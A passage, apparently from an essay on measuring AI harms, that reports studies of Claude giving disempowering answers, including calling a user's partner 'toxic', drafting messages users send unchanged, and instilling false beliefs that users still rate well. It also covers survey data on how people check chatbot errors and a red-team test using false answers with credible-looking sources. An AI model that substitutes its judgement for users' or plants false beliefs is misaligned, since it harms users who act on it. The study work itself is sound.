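| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Claude writes a message to an ex-partner, which the user sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

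Ratings fell once people appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements, but this is partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. The result for beliefs is more worrying, because users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversations well, even though some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. A person who doesn't know that a belief is false has no reason to complain about it, so a company is unlikely to find this fault by searching its thumbs-down ratings.

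The ratings are limited evidence because people who rate conversations may not be typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if users had noticed and disliked this behaviour, their ratings should have been lower than average. User approval is a poor sign of safety here, as it was with GPT-4o.

The counts are approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and over 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human rater's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated "mild" would still count towards the 95% if the model rated it "none" or "moderate". The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they missed anyone who later regretted a decision and didn't come back to say so.

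Sharma and colleagues then built a test that used only models, though they would hardly have known what to put in it without the usage records. They used a model to generate 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer, then picked the best. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model wasn't discouraging the behaviour, but it also wasn't rewarding it as strongly as raw user ratings might have.

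### What people say they do after a false answer

Surveys can cover what usage logs don't record. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, how they respond when a chatbot states something false but plausible. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% said they trusted the models slightly less and 31% much less.

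Unchanged trust could mean several things. Some participants had been sceptical from the start, while a few trusted nearly everything. About a third had never knowingly met a false answer or weren't sure whether they had. Others lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example of a false answer. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given now made them feel insecure. The 31% therefore includes some people who were reacting to the questionnaire rather than their own experience.

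Of the participants, 38% said they always verify what a model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The 38% is probably too high, because some participants who claimed to check everything also described relying on a model's summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues cite another survey in which only 27% of people in Germany said they verify AI-generated content at all. They suggest that their results hold for people from similar backgrounds because the sample was large for a qualitative study, but a larger sample doesn't correct for recruiting through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email.

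The survey is more useful for understanding people's reasons. A quarter of participants said that they check more when a mistake would matter more. One trusted answers completely when a mistake was acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right. Checking selectively in this way is sensible, but a log would show only that the person sometimes replied without challenging the answer. In a later survey of 129 people in its Claude Academy, Anthropic found that checking usually meant comparing Claude's work with something external, and that not knowing the subject was the biggest obstacle. Catching errors too late led people to form new checking habits. The main limitation of self-report is that people can't describe errors they never discovered.

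The features users ask for may not protect them. One in five participants in the 192-person survey wanted models to cite sources consistently. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, explanations that cited sources were among the most convincing, though most of the answers were wrong. A red team can treat such requests as ideas for safeguards, then test them by showing users a false answer with a respectable-looking source and seeing whether anyone checks it.

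### Privacy limits on reading logs

Chatbot conversations can contain medical histories, marital disputes and company secrets, so Anthropic's researchers had models label the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones rather than reading them individually. Sharma and colleagues found that the summaries did not always accurately reflect the conversations. In the February study of agents, Anthropic also could not inspect the underlying data by hand, and could not always tell whether a dangerous-looking action was real or part of someone else's safety test.

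Researchers can check the labels on conversations that users have agreed to share. For a study of personal conversations, Anthropic did this with those in which users had submitted feedback or reported a bug. But people who report a bug have noticed something wrong, so a label that works well on their conversations may work less well when users noticed nothing.

Privacy rules also hide rare events. Anthropic's tool drops any group of actions that comes from too few customers, since a summary might identify them, but red teams are often looking for such rare cases. Limits on how long the company keeps conversations also make slow changes hard to follow. To study trends over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Moderate and severe cases became more common in that sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers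 couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed.

Public logs such as those in *SWE-chat* avoid some of these problems because outsiders can read them and dispute the labels, but they come from early adopters willing to let strangers watch them work. A company could use both approaches, first finding a worrying pattern in its automated summaries and then inviting users to a study in which testers plant that fault and, with the participants' consent, read everything that follows.
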